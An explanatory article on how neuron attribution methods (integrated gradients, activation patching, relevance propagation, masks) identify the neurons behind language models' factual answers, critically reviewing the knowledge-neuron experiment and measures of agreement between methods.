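# Testing whether attribution methods find the neurons behind a language model's factual answers

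## Background on facts, neurons and importance scores

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to each possible continuation of a text. After the words "The capital of Ireland is", a well-trained model gives "Dublin" a high probability. No programmer entered this fact; the model computes the answer using millions or billions of numbers that were adjusted during training. An attribution method traces such an answer back to parts of the network. It gives each neuron an attribution score, a number for how much that neuron contributed to the answer. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name "knowledge neurons" for the few neurons that its method picks out for a given fact, and much later work builds on or challenges its experiment.

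If a handful of neurons carries a fact, an engineer could correct the fact when it goes out of date, or delete it when it is private, without retraining the model. But this only works if the importance scores identify the right neurons, and what "right" could mean needs some explanation.

### From a text to a predicted word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has 768 entries in BERT-base, the model that Dai and colleagues studied. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 12 in BERT-base. A layer does not overwrite a vector. It adds to it twice: first the output of an attention block, then the output of a small feed-forward network, which researchers call the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024),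 in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two additions in roughly this way, for the vector x at one token position:

x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at other positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The running sum is the residual stream.

Attention is the only step that moves information from one position to another. Each attention head computes a set of weights over the positions, takes the weighted sum of the vectors there, and adds a transformed version of that sum to the stream at the current position. Without attention, the position where the model has to predict "Dublin" would have no information about "Ireland". The MLP works at each position separately, using what the stream contains there at that point.

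After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because every component adds to the stream and the last multiplication is linear, Ferrando and colleagues can write any token's logit as a sum with one term for each attention head and each MLP. This ignores the normalisation steps that rescale the stream. The sum covers only direct effects. A component in layer 3 also changes the input of every later layer, and much of its effect on the answer may come through those layers.

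### What one neuron contributes

Inside the MLP, the model multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle, after the nonlinear function, are the neuron activations. An MLP neuron is one of these intermediate units. Writing kᵢ for the input weights of neuron i, vᵢ for its output weights and g for the nonlinear function:

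nᵢ = g(x · kᵢ)

MLP(x) = n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + … + nₘvₘ

Training fixes kᵢ and vᵢ, so only the activation nᵢ varies with the text. A neuron with activation 0 adds nothing to the stream, and doubling the activation doubles what the neuron adds without changing its direction. Newer models often have a gated MLP, which computes nᵢ from two sets of input weights, but nᵢ still scales one fixed vector. BERT-base has 3,072 neurons in each layer, or 36,864 in all. Each neuron has a separate activation at every token position, so its score always applies to a particular position or set of positions.

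Ferrando and colleagues give the usual reason for dividing the MLP into single neurons rather than some other way. Without a nonlinear function in the middle, one could rotate the intermediate vector, undo the rotation in the second matrix, and get the same output, so no single coordinate would mean anything. A nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately rules this out, which makes single neurons more likely to have a meaning of their own. It does not guarantee that they do, and a common view in the field is that the concepts a model uses are spread over many neurons at once.

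In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed reading the MLP formula as a memory, in which kᵢ is a key that matches some pattern in the text, vᵢ is the value that the layer returns when the pattern appears, and the activation measures how good the match is. They tested the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each of 160 keys drawn at random from 65,536, they collected the 25 text openings that activated it most, and graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly shared last words, and in the upper layers they were more often shared topics, such as television shows for one neuron in layer 16. The results for the values were weaker. Geva and colleagues turned each value vector into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether its top word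 was the word that followed the key's best match. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. In the upper layers the rate rose to 3.5%, which is still low but thousands of times better than chance. A typical text also activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the top word for the whole layer was not the top word of any single neuron in it. This evidence fits a sum of many memory entries better than the lookup of a single one.

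### The knowledge-neuron experiment

Geva and colleagues had studied patterns such as word endings and topics. Dai and colleagues turned to facts, and hypothesized that MLP layers store them and that a small set of neurons expresses each one. They used BERT-base, a model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides. They wrote each fact as a triple, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and gave the model prompts that left out the last item. The prompts came from ParaRel, a dataset with several expert-written wordings for each kind of relation. After dropping relations with fewer than four wordings, they had 34 relations, 27,738 facts and 253,448 prompts.

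For each fact the procedure runs as follows.

1. Take all the prompts for the fact, about nine on average.
2. For each prompt, score every MLP neuron at the position of the blank. The score is an integrated gradient: it raises the neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in 20 steps and adds up how steeply the probability of the correct answer changes along the way.
3. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score above 0.2 times the highest score.
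4. Of these, keep only the neurons that turn up in more than a set share of the prompts.

Step 4, the refining step, is meant to remove neurons that score high because of a prompt's grammar or vocabulary. Dai and colleagues hypothesized that differently worded prompts for one fact share the neurons that express the fact and few others, which can itself be tested. For each relation, they started with a cut-off of 70% of the prompts, then raised or lowered it in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact was between 2 and 5.

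The result was 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, most of them in the topmost layers. The number is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted the cut-off to make it small, so it is not purely a finding about how compactly BERT stores a fact. The rule in step 3 is also relative, so the top-scoring neuron for a prompt always passes, however low its score. The procedure therefore starts with candidates even where no neuron matters much.

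Which neurons the method selects and what happens when they are changed are both informative. For comparison, Dai and colleagues applied the same steps, with the same tuning, to a simpler score, the neuron's activation.

| Measure | Neurons chosen by integrated gradients | Neurons chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons in common, two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
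| Neurons in common, two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the correct answer's probability, activations set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the correct answer's probability, activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The neurons that integrated gradients picked out differ from fact to fact, and changing their activations in either direction moves the answer's probability as expected. This is a real result, though perhaps smaller than it looks. The percentages are relative changes in a probability, averaged over relations. A fall of 29% would take the probability of "Dublin" from 0.60 to about 0.43, and "Dublin" could easily remain the model's first choice. The suppression test is also closely related to the score, which adds up the change in probability as an activation goes from zero to its normal value. The test sets the activation back to zero, so one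 would expect high-scoring neurons to do well on it.

The activation baseline was probably weak, too. Dai and colleagues collected web texts through the Bing search engine and measured how active the chosen neurons were on them. Neurons chosen by activation averaged 2.47 on texts that mention both the subject and the answer of a fact, and 2.24 on random texts, so they seem to be highly active on nearly any text. For neurons chosen by integrated gradients, the averages were 0.485 and −0.018. The examples are more informative than the averages. Integrated gradients found two knowledge neurons for Ireland's capital, and their mean activation was 5.77 on the sentence "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" but only 1.27 on one that calls Dublin an iconic Irish destination. Both sentences contain the two names, but only the first states that Dublin is the capital.

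Dai and colleagues then tried to edit facts by changing the output weights vᵢ of each fact's knowledge neurons. They subtracted the vector for the old answer and added eight times the vector for a new one, on ten facts for each relation. The model's answer changed in 48.5% of cases, and in 34.4% it changed to the intended new answer. Editing the same number of random neurons gave 4.7% and zero. In a second trial, they tried to erase whole relations by zeroing the output weights of the 20 neurons that appeared most often for each. For places of birth, this roughly doubled the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the text), while perplexity on other relations rose by 1.1%. The erasure was less specific for places of work, where perplexity rose by 141% on the target relation and 10% on others. They presented both trials as proofs of concept and acknowledged that they had tested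 only one-word answers and fill-in-the-blank prompts, and had not studied how knowledge neurons interact.

Researchers in 2026 still score neurons, select the top ones and intervene on them. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, set the top 0.5% of neurons to zero in seven models. Accuracy on legal and other tasks mostly collapsed, while zeroing the same number of random neurons usually did far less damage. Kim and Park (2026), in *SCoNE*, multiplied the weights of five of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3-8B by seven to help the model make better use of retrieved documents. Neither study is about the recall of single facts.

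### Four claims behind one score

Suppose a method gives a set of neurons high scores for the prompt "The capital of Ireland is". Someone could take this as support for at least four claims: that the neurons influence the answer, that they are necessary for it, that they are sufficient for it, or that they store the fact. People easily confuse these claims, but each requires different evidence.

Influence is the weakest claim. It requires only that changing the activations changes the probability of "Dublin", and Dai and colleagues' suppression and amplification results support it directly.

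Neurons are necessary for an answer if the model loses the answer without them. The standard test is ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation and measures how the output changes. The replacement can be zero, an average over many texts, or the activation from a different prompt. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the last option with capitals. The model runs on a prompt about France, but with an activation inserted from a run on the same prompt about Italy. If "Paris" disappears, the original activation was necessary for the answer. The BERT experiment suppressed neurons by setting their activations to zero, but an average fall of 29% does not establish that the answers were lost. A neuron can influence an answer without being necessary for it, if other neurons push towards the same word.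 Ablating neurons that the model needs for any fluent sentence would also remove "Dublin", so a test of necessity for one fact has to check other facts too.

To show that a set of neurons is sufficient for an answer, one has to remove the other neurons under study and find that the answer survives. Dai and colleagues left the remaining 36,860 or so neurons in place, so their experiment gives no evidence about sufficiency. A related test is to start with a run in which the answer is already lost, restore the chosen neurons' original activations, and check whether the answer comes back. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that removing and restoring are not symmetric. For example, if an answer requires both neurons A and B, removing A destroys it, but restoring A alone does not bring it back. If either neuron is enough, restoring A brings the answer back, but removing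 A alone changes nothing.

None of these tests settles whether a neuron's weights store the fact. The neuron might matter because it passes on something that attention has already fetched from another position, or because it favours city names in general. Dai and colleagues measured how neurons affect the expression of a fact and hypothesised that those neurons store it. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) calls the storage claim ambitious, and *Darkness Visible* (2026) rejects it for neurons that the same method selects, though based on only 20 prompts.

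Researchers often put the general question as one of faithfulness: the degree to which an explanation matches how the model actually produces its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for treating it as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no standard may be one that no explanation can meet. For sets of neurons the word also has a narrower, numerical sense. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, hold every neuron outside the chosen set at its average activation and compute

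faithfulness = (result with only the chosen set intact − result with everything ablated) / (result of the full model − result with everything ablated)

where the result is, for example, the gap between the logits of the right and the wrong answer. A value of 1 means that the chosen set reproduces the full gap, which makes this a test of sufficiency. They pair it with completeness, where they ablate the chosen set and leave the rest alone. There the ideal value is 0, and the test is one of necessity. With about 200 neurons they came close to both ideals in Llama 3.1 8B, on a task of choosing between singular and plural verbs, which tests grammar and not the recall of facts.

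## What each scoring method measures

Measuring how much a neuron influences an answer requires comparing the model's output under the neuron's actual activation with its output under some other activation. Published scores differ in which output they measure, which other activation they use, and whether other neurons change at the same time. In the formulas below, n is a neuron's actual activation at one token position, r is the reference value that replaces it, and F is the output being measured. F(r) is the output when the neuron is set to r and the later layers recompute whatever depends on it.

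Dai and colleagues used the probability p of the correct answer as F. When only the logit of "Dublin" changes, p changes at the rate p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The same small change in the logit therefore changes p about 25 times less when the model is nearly certain. Arora and colleagues mostly used the gap between two logits, which changes at the same rate however certain the model is. But if the gap is between "Dublin" and "Paris", a neuron that raises the logits of all city names equally gets a score of zero, even if the model would not name a city without it. For questions about state capitals, they used the sum of the five highest logits, so a neuron can score high by raising the leading candidates together.

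### Activation size

The cheapest score is the activation itself:

score = n, or |n|

The activation score for every neuron can be read from one forward pass (an ordinary run of the model on the prompt). F does not appear in the formula, so the score reflects only how well the text matches the neuron's input weights, and is the same whether the answer being scored is "Dublin" or any other word. Dai and colleagues justified their activation baseline by analogy with attention weights, which researchers often use as importance scores.

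They ranked neurons by the signed value of n, a choice that matters more in newer models. In a gated MLP, an activation can be strongly negative, and the neuron then adds its output vector with the opposite sign. Arora and colleagues describe a neuron in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whose negative activations help the model name state capitals. Ranking by n instead of |n| would put such a neuron near the bottom.

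Multiplying |n| by the length of the neuron's output vector gives the length of what the neuron adds to the residual stream. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023) includes this product among the eight scores it compares. The product is a better measure than |n| alone of how much a neuron writes, but it ignores the direction, and the direction determines which words become more likely.

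### Replacing one activation

The most direct measure of influence is to change the activation and run the model again:

effect = F(n) − F(r)

Setting r to 0 gives zero-ablation, and setting it to the neuron's activation on a second prompt gives activation patching. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) defines the patching effect as an average over many pairs of prompts and subtracts in the opposite order, so its effect is negative for a neuron that supports the answer.

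The two reference values can give quite different results for the same neuron. Suppose a neuron is equally active on "The capital of Ireland is" and "The capital of France is", and raises the logits of capital cities in general. Setting its activation to zero may well lower the probability of "Dublin", but patching in its activation from the France prompt changes nothing, since the two activations are equal. Zero-ablation measures whether the neuron's output matters on this prompt, while patching measures whether the neuron carries part of the difference between Ireland and France. Patching is arguably better suited to studying the recall of one particular fact, but its result depends on the choice of the second prompt.

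Both methods are exact and need a separate run for every neuron. That is 36,864 runs per prompt for BERT-base at a single token position, and 458,752 for Llama-3-8B. Most of the other methods are designed to avoid running the model this many times.

### Estimating the effect from a gradient

The gradient ∂F/∂n is the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes slightly. If the output were a straight line in n, the gradient would give the effect of any change, large or small:

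F(n) − F(r) ≈ (n − r) · ∂F/∂n

A backward pass computes the gradients for all neurons at once, so scoring them takes one forward and one backward pass per example. With r = 0, the estimate becomes gradient times activation. Onami and colleagues used this score, with the probability of the target output as F, and treated it as a first-order approximation of the drop in probability from zeroing the neuron. They averaged the signed scores over a training set and kept the neurons with the highest averages, so a neuron that helps on some examples and hurts on others can end up with a score near zero.

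When r comes from a second prompt, the same formula is called attribution patching. It needs two forward passes for the activations and one backward pass for the gradients, which makes it practical for very large models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used it to score the MLP neurons of six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each of their 46 tasks consists of pairs of problems that differ in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and F is the difference between the logits of the two answers. The tasks cover grammar and three kinds of reasoning, not the recall of facts. Han and colleagues note that attribution patching approximates a neuron's causal role without testing it directly, so they also ran separate ablations.

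The estimate fails where the output is not close to a straight line between r and n. One way for this to happen is saturation. A notebook by Potts has a one-neuron example from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who introduced integrated gradients in 2017:

F(n) = 1 − ReLU(1 − n)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so F rises from 0 to 1 as n goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At n = 2, the gradient and the estimated effect are both 0, but setting n to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. Estimates can also be too high. For F(n) = n² at n = 1, the gradient and the estimate are both 2, while the true effect is 1.

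A neuron can raise a logit directly and lower it through later layers. When these effects nearly cancel, a moderate error in estimating one of them becomes a large error relative to the total. Suppose the direct effect is +1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of +0.1. If the gradient estimate is exact for the direct effect but off by 20% for the indirect one, the estimated total is either +0.28, almost three times the true value, or −0.08, which has the wrong sign.

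Normalisation also causes errors in linear estimates. A transformer repeatedly divides the residual stream by a measure of its spread, so a large change to the stream also changes the divisor. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching, as arguing that this is the main reason the method gives poor estimates on the residual stream. Nanda also found linear estimates unreliable for the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, which works like an extension of the token embedding.

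Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured the error of attribution patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which a model has to work out which of two people receives an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, its estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the results of actual activation patching, which made them practically useless. This is a reason to be cautious about the method, but it doesn't measure the error on single neurons, because they patched the complete output of an MLP at once. A single neuron usually changes the residual stream far less, and a linear estimate should be more accurate for a small change, though cancellation and saturation can affect single neurons too.

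Kramár and colleagues proposed an early remedy, AtP*, in 2024. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe it as a more reliable version of attribution patching that still scales to large models. Their method, RelP, changes the backward pass instead.

### Integrated gradients for a single neuron

Integrated gradients deals with curvature by using gradients from the whole way between the reference value and the actual one. In equation 5 of their paper, Dai and colleagues define the score of a neuron as

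score = n · ∫₀¹ F′(αn) dα

where F′(αn) is the gradient of the answer's probability when the neuron has the value αn. The accompanying definition assigns a value to one neuron only, and leaves the rest of the model to compute as usual.

For a single neuron this integral has a simple answer. Substitute u = αn, so that n dα = du:

n · ∫₀¹ F′(αn) dα = ∫₀ⁿ F′(u) du = F(n) − F(0)

The last step uses the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which adding up the slope of a curve between two points gives the difference in their heights. F(n) is the model's normal output on the prompt and F(0) is its output with the neuron set to zero, so the score is the effect of zero-ablating that neuron. In the saturation example, the score is F(2) − F(0) = 1, which is correct.

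In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum. Dai and colleagues evaluate the gradient at m = 20 evenly spaced points:

score ≈ (n/m) · [F′(n/m) + F′(2n/m) + … + F′(n)]

For F(n) = n² at n = 1, this gives 1.05 instead of 1, an error of 5%. The error can be larger if the gradient has a sharp peak between two of the points. With m = 1, the formula uses only the gradient at the actual activation, so it reduces to gradient times activation.

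If the program follows equation 5, zeroing neurons one at a time on the prompts that produced the scores cannot test the method independently. It computes the same quantity again, so it shows only how accurate the 20-step sum is. One extra forward pass per neuron gives the exact value without any gradients. The suppression experiment that Dai and colleagues ran differs slightly from this test because they zeroed about four neurons together and had selected them across several wordings. Their result therefore contains some information about how the neurons combine. Doubling the activations adds more information, because the path used for the scores only runs from zero to n.

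The open-source reimplementation *knowledge neurons* extends the procedure to GPT models, which predict the next word instead of filling in a blank. It uses the last position of the prompt by default. If an answer has several tokens, it computes the gradients for each token and averages them.

### Scaling a whole layer together

The argument above depends on moving one neuron while leaving its neighbours alone. A program can also scale all the neurons in a layer at once, from zero to their actual values n₁, …, n_N, and read off every neuron's gradient along the way:

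scoreᵢ = nᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂F(αn₁, …, αn_N)/∂nᵢ dα

This looks almost the same, and it is much cheaper, since 20 backward passes serve the entire layer. But the quantity is different. The scores now add up to the effect of removing the layer's neurons together:

score₁ + … + score_N = F(n₁, …, n_N) − F(0, …, 0)

Each score is a neuron's share of the joint effect of scaling up all the neurons in a layer together. This share can be larger or smaller than the effect of removing the neuron alone. Much of the scaling also puts the model in states it never reaches without intervention. For example, at the first of 20 steps, all 3,072 neurons of a BERT layer have a twentieth of their normal activation.

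It matters which version Dai and colleagues ran, and their reported running time is a clue. Taken literally, equation 5 needs 36,864 × 20 gradient computations per prompt, or about 6.6 million for a fact with nine prompts. They report an average of 13.3 seconds per fact on NVIDIA V100 graphics processors, which would mean about 500,000 gradient computations a second. That is not plausible for a model of BERT's size without an enormous number of processors. Scaling all the neurons in a layer together, for each of the 12 layers, takes 12 × 20 × 9 = 2,160 computations, or about 160 a second, which is an ordinary rate. The program therefore probably scaled neurons jointly, but the running time doesn't prove this, and anyone applying the identity to the published scores should check the released code first.

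Arora and colleagues' equation also varies a single neuron, starting from its value on a second prompt or from zero. But they report ten backward passes for the method, which is too few to compute a separate path for each of hundreds of thousands of neurons.

Zeroing a single neuron is a more informative test with joint scaling, because a high score no longer guarantees that zeroing the neuron will have an effect. The score and the effect are still related, and they would be nearly equal in a layer whose neurons hardly interact.

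### Conductance

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed integrated gradients for a network's inputs, not its internal neurons. Their path scales all the inputs together, from a reference input to the actual one. Arora and colleagues review several ways of extending this to neurons, and regard conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan proposed in 2019, as arguably the most principled. It keeps the path over inputs, and lets the neuron's activation move as the changing input makes it move. Over m steps, with nₖ for the activation at step k:

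score ≈ Σₖ (∂F/∂n at step k) · (nₖ − nₖ₋₁)

This score measures how much of the output's change between the two inputs passes through the neuron. Computing it for all neurons together takes one forward and one backward pass per step.

IG-inputs is similar to conductance, but it averages the gradients first and then multiplies the average by the neuron's total change. The two methods agree if the activation changes at an even rate, but can otherwise give very different results. Suppose the gradient is 0 in the first step and 2 in the second, and the activation stays at 0 in the first step and rises to 1 in the second. Conductance gives 0 · 0 + 2 · 1 = 2, while IG-inputs multiplies an average gradient of 1 by a total change of 1, which gives 1. Arora and colleagues call the IG-inputs formula a misspecified version of the path integral.

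The names of these methods vary between papers. Onami and colleagues describe the knowledge neuron score as an adaptation of conductance. Under Arora and colleagues' definitions, it is a different variant, IG-activations, which interpolates the activation and keeps the input fixed.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share, called its relevance, among the units that feed into it, and so on backwards. A unit's relevance is its activation times a coefficient ρ that depends on the layers above. Most rules for computing ρ aim for conservation, meaning that the total relevance in one layer should equal the total in the next.

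RelP puts this coefficient into the formula for attribution patching, in place of the gradient:

score = (n − r) · ρ

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compute ρ with a backward pass that treats some parts of the model as constants. The forward pass stays the same. The main rules for a transformer are as follows.

- In normalisation steps, the divisor is a constant.
- In an activation function such as GELU, which has the form z · Φ(z), the factor Φ(z) is a constant.
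- In attention, the weights over positions are constants, and only the vectors that they combine can vary.
- Where the model multiplies two varying quantities, as in a gated MLP, the gradient counts half.

The last rule prevents double counting. Once the activation function's factor is held constant, a gated neuron is a product of two linear functions of the layer's input. Doubling the input makes the product four times as large, so the input times the gradient is twice the neuron's actual value. Without the rule, the attribution would double at every gated MLP along a path. Arora and colleagues show that with the rule, the scores add up correctly without numerical integration.

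Like attribution patching, RelP takes two forward passes and one backward pass, or one forward pass instead of two when the reference value is zero. In the experiment on GPT-2 Large, RelP's correlation with activation patching was 0.956, again for whole MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues were the first to apply RelP to single MLP neurons.

But RelP misses some effects because it treats so much of the model as constant. If a neuron mainly changes which tokens a later attention head attends to, RelP leaves that effect out of the neuron's score, because it holds attention weights fixed in the backward pass. Activation patching would measure the effect in full. RelP's users must also choose among several rules for linear layers, one of which favours positive contributions over negative ones. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that finding suitable rules takes some work for each kind of model.

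### Direct contributions to the answer

The methods so far try to include everything that happens after the neuron. Yu and Ananiadou leave the later layers out. They take the residual stream s just before the MLP adds to it, add one neuron's output n·v, and convert both versions directly into probabilities with the model's output matrix:

score = log p(answer | s + n·v) − log p(answer | s)

The score measures how much more likely the answer would become if the model added the neuron's output and then predicted the next token immediately, skipping all later layers. Computing it requires no gradients, only one run of the model to get all the activations and a multiplication by the output matrix for each neuron.

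Simpler versions use n·v without s, for example by ranking the answer among the words whose logits v raises most. Yu and Ananiadou illustrate what these leave out with a four-word vocabulary. The logits from s are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the first word has a probability of 0.03. A neuron that adds 3, 1, 1 and 1 raises this to 0.20. Another that adds 6, 4, 4 and 4 also raises it to 0.20, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Scoring the neurons by what they add to the first word's logit would rate the second twice as important, although both have the same effect on the probabilities. If the first neuron is twice as active, it adds 6, 2, 2 and 2, and the probability becomes 0.64. The change in probability depends on the neuron's activation, its whole output vector and the existing stream.

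One reason to use the log increase in probability is that the scores of several neurons should then add up, at least roughly, to the score of the group. Without the logarithm, neurons in early layers would hardly count, because the answer is still unlikely there. A neuron that lifts the answer's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds almost nothing to the probability, but its log increase is the same as that of a neuron that lifts it from 0.05 to 0.5. In Llama-7B, the plain probability increase selected neurons only from layers 23 to 31, while the log increase selected them from layers 17 to 31.

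Yu and Ananiadou call the neurons that contribute directly in this way value neurons. A neuron in layer 3 may add nothing towards "Dublin" itself and yet be the reason that a value neuron in layer 25 becomes active. They call such a neuron a query neuron and give it a separate score, the inner product of its output with the input weights k of the value neuron:

score = (n·v) · k

where n and v belong to the query neuron. This is its direct contribution to the number that determines the value neuron's activation. It leaves out the nonlinear function, which in their view usually does not affect the ranking, and any route through the layers in between.

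Activation patching doesn't separate direct effects from indirect ones, so a query neuron can score as high as the value neuron it activates. If one method lists mostly neurons from late layers and another lists many from early layers, the reason may simply be that the first measures direct effects and the second measures total effects.

### Learned masks

All these scores treat neurons separately, or divide up the effect of a fixed group. A learned mask involves a search over groups. It multiplies every activation nᵢ by a number mᵢ between 0 and 1, and adjusts these numbers by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. The aim is to keep the answer likely with as few neurons as possible:

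minimise −log p(answer | m₁n₁, …, m_N n_N) + λ · penalty(m)

The final mask value mᵢ is the neuron's score. In Slimming, the penalty is the sum of the mask values. Hard Concrete treats each mask value as a random quantity that can be exactly 0 or 1, and its penalty is the expected number of neurons left on. The constant λ sets how large a drop in probability is acceptable for removing one more neuron, so the resulting set has no single correct size. Training also needs a forward and a backward pass at every step, and different starting points can lead to different final mask values.

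A mask measures something close to sufficiency, meaning whether the neurons it keeps are enough to produce the answer when the others are set to zero. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2024) tests Hard Concrete, a masking method, alongside other methods on planted information in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

### Two toy networks

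Two very small networks show how much the methods can differ even without approximation error. In each, two neurons have activations a = b = 1 and a reference value of zero. The first network outputs min(1, a + b), and the second outputs a · b. Both outputs equal 1, and removing the two neurons together reduces each output to 0.

The first network is redundant because either neuron alone brings the output to its maximum, as when two neurons both push strongly towards "Dublin". Removing a leaves the output unchanged at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, and removing b has the same result. The local gradient is also 0, because a + b = 2 is already past the point where the output stops rising. Scaling both neurons together by α gives an output of min(1, 2α), which rises until α = 0.5 and then stays flat. Each neuron has a gradient of 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its score is 0.5.

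In the second network, the neurons work only in combination, as if one stood for "capital" and the other for "Ireland". Removing either brings the output to 0, so each has an effect of 1, and the two effects sum to 2 although the output is only 1. With joint scaling, the gradient for a is the current value of b, which is α. The integral of α from 0 to 1 is 0.5, so a and, by symmetry, b each get 0.5.

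| Method | min(1, a + b) | a · b |
|---|---|---|
| Activation size | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Zero-ablation of one neuron, or integrated gradients along its own path | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients, both neurons scaled together | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Smallest set that keeps the output at 1 | either neuron | both neurons |
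| Removing both neurons together | 1 | 1 |

The row for relevance propagation uses the rules for activation functions and products. In the first network, a + b = 2 is multiplied by 0.5 to give an output of 1, and treating that factor as constant gives each neuron half of the output. In the second network, the half rule turns 1 into 0.5. The row on the smallest set shows what a learned mask is meant to find. In the redundant network, the mask could keep a on one run and b on the next.

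In the redundant network, the two different scores for neuron a are both correct. Removing a alone does not change the output, and a also accounts for half of the effect that the two neurons have together. Someone who wants to delete a fact needs to know about both neurons, and scores from single ablations would miss them. Joint scaling finds them, but it gives the same 0.5 in both networks, so it does not distinguish a neuron that has a substitute from one that the answer depends on. In the saturation example, gradient times activation is wrong, because it is supposed to estimate the effect of removing a neuron but gives 0 for one whose removal lowers the output by 1. When two methods select different neurons in a real model, they may be measuring different effects, or one may be estimating an effect incorrectly, and the lists of neurons alone do not show which.

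## Whether different methods pick the same neurons

Running two attribution methods on "The capital of Ireland is" gives two ranked lists of neurons. A large overlap between the lists suggests that both methods have found the right neurons. This evidence is weaker if the lists would overlap substantially by chance, or if the two methods could be making the same mistakes.

### Measures of overlap

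The simplest measure is top-k overlap: take the k highest-scoring neurons from each list and count how many appear in both. The Jaccard index divides this count by the number of neurons that appear in at least one of the two lists. If two lists of length k have s neurons in common, the index is

J = s / (2k − s)

Two lists of 50 neurons that share 44 have a Jaccard index of 44/56 = 0.79, but if they share only half, the index is 1/3. Unequal lengths also lower the index. A list of 10 contained in a list of 20 gets 0.5.

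Spearman correlation compares complete rankings instead. If dᵢ is the difference between neuron i's positions in two rankings of N neurons, then

ρ = 1 − 6 · (d₁² + … + d_N²) / (N(N² − 1))

Spearman correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. It treats every position alike, which makes it a poor way to compare rankings of neurons, because most neurons hardly matter for any one answer. If two methods agree exactly on the top 20 of 3,072 neurons and order the rest at random, their Spearman correlation is about 0.02.

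Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the list. Let A_d be the fraction of the top d neurons that the two rankings share. Then

RBO = (1 − p) · (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

where p, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights fall. With p = 0.9, the first ten positions determine about 86% of the score.

Whether two rankings appear to agree can depend on k, the number of top-ranked items compared. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) applied one method to models before and after instruction tuning and compared the connections between components that it ranked highest. For Qwen-2.5-3B, the Jaccard index was 0.67 for the top 10 connections, 0.39 for the top 50 and 0.35 for the top 1,000. They had fixed the cut-off at 50, because anyone free to choose it could have called the overlap high or low.

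### What chance alone would give

Two random picks of k neurons out of N share k²/N neurons on average. For picks of 20 from the 3,072 neurons in one BERT-base layer, that is 0.13 neurons. The expected Jaccard index of two random picks is roughly f/(2 − f), where f = k/N is the fraction selected. At f = 0.3, it is about 0.18. An index of 0.2 would therefore be far above chance for two lists of 20 but barely above chance for two selections of 30%. At 30%, *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) reports a mean index of about 0.63 to 0.68 between attribution methods, well above chance.

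Unrelated rankings of N neurons have an expected Spearman correlation of 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√(N − 1). The standard deviation is 0.018 for 3,072 neurons but 0.23 for 20, so a correlation of 0.3 on a short list is weak evidence of agreement. For rank-biased overlap with p = 0.9, the chance level is 10/N, or about 0.003 for 3,072 neurons.

A hypergeometric test turns the chance level into a p-value. The probability that two random lists of length k share exactly s neurons is

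P(s) = C(k, s) · C(N − k, k − s) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up P(s) from the observed overlap upwards gives the probability of an overlap at least that large. For lists of 20 from 3,072, 12% of random pairs share at least one neuron, 0.7% share two or more, and fewer than 0.03% share three or more. Sharing three neurons out of 20 is thus highly significant, even though the lists disagree about the other 17. The test can rule out chance, but it doesn't show that the agreement is large.

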